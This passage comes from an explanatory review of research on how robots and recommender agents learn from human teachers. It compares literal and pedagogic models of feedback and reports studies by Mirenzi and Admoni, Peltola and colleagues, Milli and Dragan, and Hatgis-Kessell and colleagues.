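Her own pair seemed to be worth two bits but gave the robot only one. The wasted bit reduced the drift, so she would slowly catch up without help, but she would use up lessons doing so. A statement from the robot reduces the drift without using up a lesson. These bit counts are exact only if each pair rules out possibilities completely. The robot in the simulations only made them less probable, so Mirenzi and Admoni measured its drift another way.

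The paper compares two kinds of statement, each a pair of arrangements. A *mean statement* summarises what the robot believes on average. A *ToM-2 statement*, named after second-order theory of mind, is the true statement that would remove the most drift from the teacher's model, as the robot imagines that model. The mean statement often repeats what the teacher already knows, while the ToM-2 statement targets what she missed. In one example with two bits of drift, the ToM-2 statement removes all of it and the mean statement removes 0.68 bits.

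In simulations with 10 to 30 features, the number of rounds needed to reach a fixed level of accuracy grew in proportion to the number of features. Four teachers took turns of two rounds each:

| Who chooses the pairs | Rounds per feature | Rounds with 20 features |
|---|---|---|
| The robot | 1.6 | 32 |
| Teachers whose models are always up to date | 0.8 | 16 |
| Teachers who receive no statements | 1.1 | 22 |
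| Teachers who receive ToM-2 statements | 0.95 | 19 |

Drift therefore added about 0.3 rounds per feature, and ToM-2 statements removed half of that. Mean statements helped with 10 features, but with 20 or more they made no difference or did slightly worse than no statements. Even teachers with outdated models were much faster than a robot choosing its own questions. In these simulations, though, the robot knew each teacher's model exactly, which it couldn't do with a person.

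Mirenzi and Admoni then asked 101 people to teach a simulated robot where to put a fork, a knife and a cup around a plate. In each condition, participants taught eight of the 16 rounds, taking turns with a simulated co-teacher whose lessons were hidden. When the robot made a statement, participants had to restate it in their own words or write "not sure" before continuing.

The robot's final beliefs were closer to the true goal with ToM-2 statements than with no statements (p = 0.006) or mean statements (p = 0.018). Both effects were small. The larger, relative to no statements, was 0.30 standard deviations of the within-person differences. If those differences are normally distributed, ToM-2 statements would bring the robot's final beliefs closer to the true goal than no statements would for about 62% of people.

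The final result also includes what the robot learned from the co-teacher, who always knew exactly what the robot believed. A better test of the human teachers is how much the robot improved during their own rounds. ToM-2 statements still beat silence there (0.24 standard deviations, p = 0.038), but their advantage over mean statements was only 0.07 standard deviations and could easily be chance (p = 0.476). The study is therefore reasonable evidence that telling people what a robot knows helps them teach it, but weak evidence that the robot needs to model their beliefs to decide what to tell them.

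The robot models what the teacher thinks the robot knows, but it takes her comparisons literally. When she prefers one arrangement to another, it learns from that preference and infers nothing from her choice of that pair. This works because the simulated teachers never misstate a preference, however carefully they choose which pairs to show. Someone who gave a false preference to steer the robot, as the film user does with *The Hobbit*, would mislead it.

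## What the agent gains by modelling the plan, and what a wrong assumption costs

An agent can misread people by taking them literally when they are steering it, or by expecting steering when they are being honest. Peltola and colleagues compared the two mistakes in simulations and ran a small study with people, and their results favour an agent that allows for planning. But Milli and Dragan tested similar agents on demonstrations from people and found the literal agent safer.

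### Every pairing of human and agent

The simulations use the word search from earlier. For each of 100 runs, Peltola and colleagues drew 100 words at random and made one the target, which the agent tried to find by asking 30 questions. The honest human answered with the probabilities given by the passive formula, and the planning human looked one step ahead with β = 20. Agents that expected planning also assumed β = 20, a value that a real agent would have to guess.

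The main score was the total relevance of the words the agent asked about. A second score measured how often the agent would rank two random words correctly by relevance.

| Human | What the agent expects | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | Honest answers | Baseline |
| Planning | Honest answers | Clearly better than the baseline |
| Planning | Planned answers | Better still |
| Honest | Planned answers | Clearly worse than the baseline |
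| Honest | A mixture of the two | About the same as the baseline |
| Planning | A mixture of the two | About as good as expecting planned answers |

When the human planned her answers, the agent did better even if it took them at face value, because they moved it towards relevant words sooner. It did better still when it modelled her planning.

The loss with an honest human probably has a lot to do with her answering "no" to most words. A passive agent can explain a run of "no" answers by concluding that she finds few words relevant, but a teaching-aware agent can't, because her general liking for items cancels out of the planning formula. It has to treat every "no" as a choice of one set of next words over another. In the earlier example with ten items on a line, it would take an honest "no" to item 6 as evidence that she wants to move away from the higher peak, where her favourite items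 are.

The mixture agent, which learns how much weight to give each reading, avoided this loss and kept the gain. The pattern also held with 500 words instead of 100, and with data on wines and leaves instead of words. When more of the words counted as relevant, steering a passive agent helped less because honest answers were already more informative, but a planning human and a teaching-aware agent still did considerably better than the baseline.

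When the human planned two, three or four steps ahead and the agent knew this, they also collected more reward than with one-step plans. The improvement was largest at three and four steps.

Careless planning removed much of the benefit. When Peltola and colleagues repeated the simulation with β = 10 and β = 5 for both human and agent, performance fell markedly at low values, because a human with a lower β chooses the worse answer more often. In this version, the value of a word is 6 times its similarity to the target, plus a constant. Suppose a "yes" leads to a next word that is on average 0.02 more similar to the target than the next word after a "no". The human then gives the better answer 92% of the time at β = 20, 77% at β = 10 and 65% at β = 5. An agent that knows β will give her answers less weight, but it can't recover the information lost through her mistakes. Honest answers don't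 have this problem, because β plays no part in the passive formula.

### Ten people and twenty words

Peltola and colleagues then tried the mixture agent on ten university students and researchers. In each round, they gave the participant a target word, and the agent asked up to 15 questions about which words were relevant to it. Each of the 20 words served as the target once with a passive agent and once with the mixture agent, in random order. The researchers didn't tell participants which agent they were facing. They asked participants to help the system find the word as fast as possible and offered an extra cinema ticket to those who did it quickly enough.

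The mixture agent earned more reward on average, and the difference reached p < 0.01 after 12 questions. The target was worth 1 and every other word noticeably less, so an agent did well mainly by finding the target early and then returning to it. This was not very hard with so few words, since an agent picking words at random without repeats would find the target in three quarters of the rounds.

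This result shows that the mixture agent worked better, but it is much weaker evidence that the participants planned. Çelikok and colleagues, a group that includes the same researchers, present it as support for modelling users as planners. Suppose the target is "cat" and the agent asks about "dog". An honest person and a planner who wants the agent to ask about more animals would both say "yes". The mixture agent draws a more confident conclusion from that answer, as it did in the earlier example with two items.

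That extra confidence also helps with honest people if they answer more consistently than the passive formula assumes, which they probably do. The simulated honest human in effect tosses a weighted coin, so she might call a moderately relevant word relevant in one round and irrelevant in the next. A real person who thinks "dog" is relevant to "cat" will usually say so every time.

With the simulated honest human, the mixture agent did no better than the passive one, so the participants must have differed from the simulated human in some useful way. They may have planned their answers or just been consistent. Peltola and colleagues report the rewards but not how often people gave false answers or how much weight the agent finally gave to planning. Even a high weight would not prove planning, because consistent honest answers also raise it.

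A useful control would have been a passive agent whose formula makes the probability of a "yes" rise more sharply with relevance. It could also draw strong conclusions from consistent answers, without modelling what the human expects it to do next.

### Why one mismatch is worse than the other

Milli and Dragan prove a general result about which mistake costs more. It covers any game in which the human and the agent share one payoff, which includes cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. Write U(human, agent) for that payoff. A literal agent gives the best possible response to a literal human. A pedagogic human then changes her behaviour to suit the literal agent, and a pedagogic agent gives the best possible response to her. The proof takes three steps:

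1. The pedagogic agent is the best response to the pedagogic human, so U(pedagogic, pedagogic) ≥ U(pedagogic, literal).
2. The pedagogic human does at least as well with the literal agent as the literal human does, so U(pedagogic, literal) ≥ U(literal, literal).
3. The literal agent is the best response to the literal human, so U(literal, literal) ≥ U(literal, pedagogic).

Together, these inequalities show that a literal agent with a pedagogic human never does worse than a pedagogic agent with a literal human. Step 2 holds even if the human plans badly, as long as her planning doesn't make things worse. The other two steps are more demanding, because the agent has to respond as well as possible to the human it expects. Its model of her must therefore be accurate, including her mistakes.

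Peltola and colleagues' simulations produced the same order. A planning human with a teaching-aware agent came first, then a planning human with a passive agent, then an honest human with a passive agent, and last an honest human with a teaching-aware agent. The proof didn't guarantee this, because their agents use approximations and don't respond perfectly.

A designer can't choose between the pedagogic and the literal agent from the ranking alone, because each is still better than the other with the kind of human it assumes. The designer also needs to know how large the gain and the loss are and how many people are of each kind.

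Milli and Dragan's example of the robot and the grass can illustrate this with some invented payoffs. Suppose that a shortcut across the grass is worth 3 if grass is allowed and −1 if it is forbidden, and that staying on the pavement is worth 0. After seeing the human on the pavement, the literal robot still gives grass a one-in-three chance of being allowed, which is enough to make the shortcut worth the risk. The pedagogic robot stays off the grass. If grass is allowed half the time, the average payoffs are:

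| Human | Robot | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic | Pedagogic | 1.5 |
| Pedagogic | Literal | 1.0 |
| Literal | Literal | 1.0 |
| Literal | Pedagogic | 0.75 |

The pedagogic robot gains 0.5 with a pedagogic human and loses 0.25 with a literal one, so it is the better choice if more than a third of people are pedagogic. In general, the share of pedagogic people must exceed the loss divided by the sum of the gain and the loss.

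### People who were trying to teach

To measure the gain and the loss with real people, Milli and Dragan reanalysed an experiment from *Showing versus Doing*. The original researchers recruited 60 people and excluded two for missing data. Participants crossed a grid of coloured tiles to reach a goal worth 10 points, and lost 2 points whenever they stepped on a dangerous tile. Each of the three colours, orange, purple and cyan, could be safe or dangerous, which gives eight possible sets of rules. Participants always knew which set applied.

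One group earned points only for their own route. The researchers told the other group, the teaching group, that another person would watch their route and then cross a different grid, and that this person's points would be added to their bonus. People in the teaching group took detours through several safe colours and often walked back and forth over them. On average, they revisited tiles 1.38 times, compared with 0.10 times in the first group.

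*Showing versus Doing* had already reported that a standard IRL algorithm, which assumes that nobody is teaching, learned the rules better from the teaching group. This result corresponds to the second step of the proof, but with real people.

Milli and Dragan gave the same routes to a literal and a pedagogic agent and counted how often each agent's best guess among the eight sets of rules was correct. As the proof predicts, the pedagogic agent was significantly less accurate with the literal group than the literal agent was with the teaching group. But the literal agent was slightly more accurate than the pedagogic agent even with the teaching group, though that difference was small enough to be due to chance. The pedagogic agent therefore did worse with the literal group and no better with the teaching group, so no mix of these two groups would have justified using it.

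The pedagogic agent used a leading model of teaching from cognitive science, with parameters that earlier researchers had chosen to match human demonstrations. It was more accurate than the literal agent with simulated humans who followed that model exactly, but the problem was that real teachers didn't follow it.

### How real teachers differ from the model

Milli and Dragan first suspected that some people in the teaching group weren't really teaching. The literal model better described 89.7% of the people in the literal group, but the pedagogic model better described only 70.0% of those in the teaching group. When they simulated a population in which 30% of the supposed teachers acted literally, the pedagogic agent's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points, to 90%, while the literal agent's accuracy hardly changed.

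They also tried a model in which each person chooses between the two styles at every step, taking a pedagogic step with probability α. The best single value of α for the whole teaching group was 0.5, and the pedagogic agent was 97% accurate with humans simulated at that value. But the best values for individuals tended towards 0 or 1, and when the simulated humans used those values, the agent's accuracy fell to 90% again.

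Variation between people therefore explains only part of the result. Even at 90%, the pedagogic agent would have beaten the literal one. Milli and Dragan conclude that people must also depart from the model in unidentified ways, and that the literal agent copes better with these.

A simpler experiment in *Showing versus Doing* suggests what such departures might look like. People walked to one of three goals, and for the goal in the lower right corner the teaching model predicted the same routes whether or not they were teaching. But the people who were teaching swerved on more trials (0.83 on average, against 0.26 for those who were not). The researchers suggest that the teachers were trying to signal that they were heading straight for the goal. An agent that assumes every step carries a message, but has the wrong list of possible messages, could misinterpret a swerve.

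### Better predictions, worse inferences

The pedagogic agent's guesses didn't improve when Milli and Dragan gave it the step-by-step mixture, even though the mixture described the teaching group far better than either pure model. Estimating how pedagogic each person was made no difference either.

Their explanation is that predicting behaviour from goals and inferring goals from behaviour are different tasks, and a model can get better at the first while getting worse at the second. They prove this with a small numerical example, which works just as well with film fans. Suppose nine people see a fantasy film and respond like this:

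| | Like | No reaction | Dislike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three fantasy fans | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Six thriller fans | 0 | 2 | 4 |

Model A matches these proportions exactly. Model B is right about fantasy fans but swaps two figures for thriller fans, predicting that two thirds of them will not react and one third will click "dislike". Model A is the better predictor, since it makes the nine responses four times as probable as Model B does.

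Now let a recommender use each model to work out who likes what, starting from even odds. A "like" or a "dislike" gives the answer away under both models. The three people who didn't react are the difficult cases, and two of them are thriller fans. Model A gives each of them a 50% chance of being one, while model B gives them 67%. The probability of getting all nine people right is 12.5% with model A and 14.8% with model B. (The paper misprints the figure for model B, but its conclusion is correct.)

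The example depends on the recommender having a wrong prior. It assumes equal numbers of thriller and fantasy fans, but there are twice as many thriller fans. If it started from the true proportions, model A would win by 14.8% to 12.8%. On average, no model can beat a perfect one combined with the right prior.

But designers don't have perfect models, and an imperfect model can get better at prediction without getting better at inference. A recommender could predict clicks much better by learning that people click more on Fridays, but this wouldn't help it tell a fantasy fan from a thriller fan. Something similar may have happened with the mixture. Mixing even 1% of one style into the other greatly improved the fit, as one would expect if each pure model gave almost no probability to a few of the steps people took. For instance, if the pedagogic model gives a step a one-in-a-million chance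 and the literal model gives it 50%, adding 1% of the literal model makes that step about 5,000 times more probable. The mixture then predicts the route much better, but the agent may have learned nothing new about which tiles are safe.

This also limits Peltola and colleagues' mixture agent. It did well in their simulations because every simulated human was one of the two kinds it expected. Modelling both kinds protects the agent against confusing planned feedback with honest feedback, but not against people who do something else.

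### More control for the human

Another reply, from Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, is that a robot gives the human more control when it expects the human to plan. Their block-building task can be used to check what drawbacks this control has.

Suppose that four in five people want the L, as the robot expects, and that everyone chooses carefully. The literal robot builds the L wherever the person puts her block, so it is right 80% of the time with either kind of person. The planning robot takes a block at the side as a sign that she wants the other shape. With people who plan, it is always right. But a literal person who wants the L puts her block at the side half the time, and the planning robot then builds the wrong shape. It is right only 60% of the time with literal people, so it does better than the literal robot only if more than half of people plan.

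The argument about control still has some force, because someone who wants the less common shape can always get it from the planning robot and never from the literal one. A designer might accept more mistakes overall to make that possible. The advantage disappears if the robots start out giving the less common shape more than a one-in-three chance, because the literal robot then responds to the person's block in the same way as the planning robot.

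### Training people to fit the model

A designer could try to make people behave more like the agent's model of them, instead of improving the model. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested this with their driving clips. People can judge these clips by the reward collected so far or by how close the driving comes to the best possible.

In the first experiment, the researchers displayed the relevant number next to each clip, and people's choices moved towards the intended model for both models (p < 0.01). This isn't practical, because a designer who could calculate those numbers would already know the reward function. In the second, the researchers taught people to work out the number, with ten people in each group. This also moved choices towards the intended model for both models (p < 0.01).

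The effect didn't always carry over to a new task. After training on the driving game, people judged clips of a spaceship. Those who had learned to add up rewards kept doing so, but those who had learned to compare each clip with the best possible driving showed no detectable change. This second group also reported more trouble focusing, and the researchers suspect that the calculation tired them out.

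The easiest method was to change the question. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved people towards judging by collected reward (p < 0.05). Asking which path showed better decision-making had a smaller effect, which could be due to chance. In a version of the game with random events, a question meant to encourage a third way of judging moved people significantly towards a model the researchers hadn't intended.

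The agent didn't always learn better when people's choices fitted the model more closely. People trained to add up rewards made choices that fitted the corresponding model much better than untrained people's did, yet the agent learned worse reward functions from them. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the model itself, which can leave the reward function ambiguous. In the spaceship task, the agent learned better reward functions from people trained to judge by the best possible driving, although their choices fitted the corresponding model no better than before. Both results are real examples of the gap Milli and Dragan describe between predicting people's choices and inferring their reward functions.

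None of these experiments tried to make people plan their feedback or stop planning it. The results suggest that a designer could influence whether people plan, perhaps just by asking "Did you enjoy this film?" instead of showing an unexplained thumbs up. Milli and Dragan instead suggest building simple agents that people find easy to teach. A literal agent with a pedagogic human comes second in their ranking, and it doesn't have to infer whether anyone is teaching it.

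### The comparison that is missing

The two sets of human results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies differ in almost every respect:

| | Peltola and colleagues | Milli and Dragan |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Yes-or-no answers | Whole routes across a grid |
| Interaction | The agent chose each question after seeing the last answer | The agents analysed finished routes |
| Whom people thought they were teaching | A computer system | Another person |
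| Main comparison | Mixture agent and passive agent | Pedagogic agent and literal agent |
| Measure | Relevance of the words the agent asked about | Correct guesses about the rules |

A passive agent learns very little from a single "yes", so another agent had plenty of room to do better. But a literal agent already learns a lot from a whole route, especially if the person has taken care to walk over every safe colour. Peltola and colleagues also never tested real people with an agent that expects only planning, which was the agent that did badly with honest humans in their simulations.

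No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated either comparison with new participants. The recent experiments with people test something else. Callaghan and colleagues found that, after ordinary remarks from the learner, teachers placed more informative cards if the learner used a model of the teacher to decide when to say more than if it said more at random moments (p < 0.025 for the smaller of two effects). This benefit of modelling the teacher comes from what the learner tells her, not from how it interprets her cards. The same is true of Mirenzi and Admoni's robot. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's test had no human participants.

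A better experiment would repeat the word search with many more people. The researchers would ask half of them to answer each question honestly and the other half to say whatever gets the agent to the target fastest. Each person would play with a passive agent, a passive agent with a steeper formula, and the mixture agent. Afterwards, everyone would rate how relevant each word really was, so the researchers could count the false answers.

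The important comparison is between the mixture agent and the steeper passive agent. If the mixture agent does better only with people who are trying to steer, its advantage comes from recognising their plans. If the two agents do equally well with people who are steering and people who aren't, the earlier gain probably came from consistent answers, and a designer could get it by changing one number in the passive formula.
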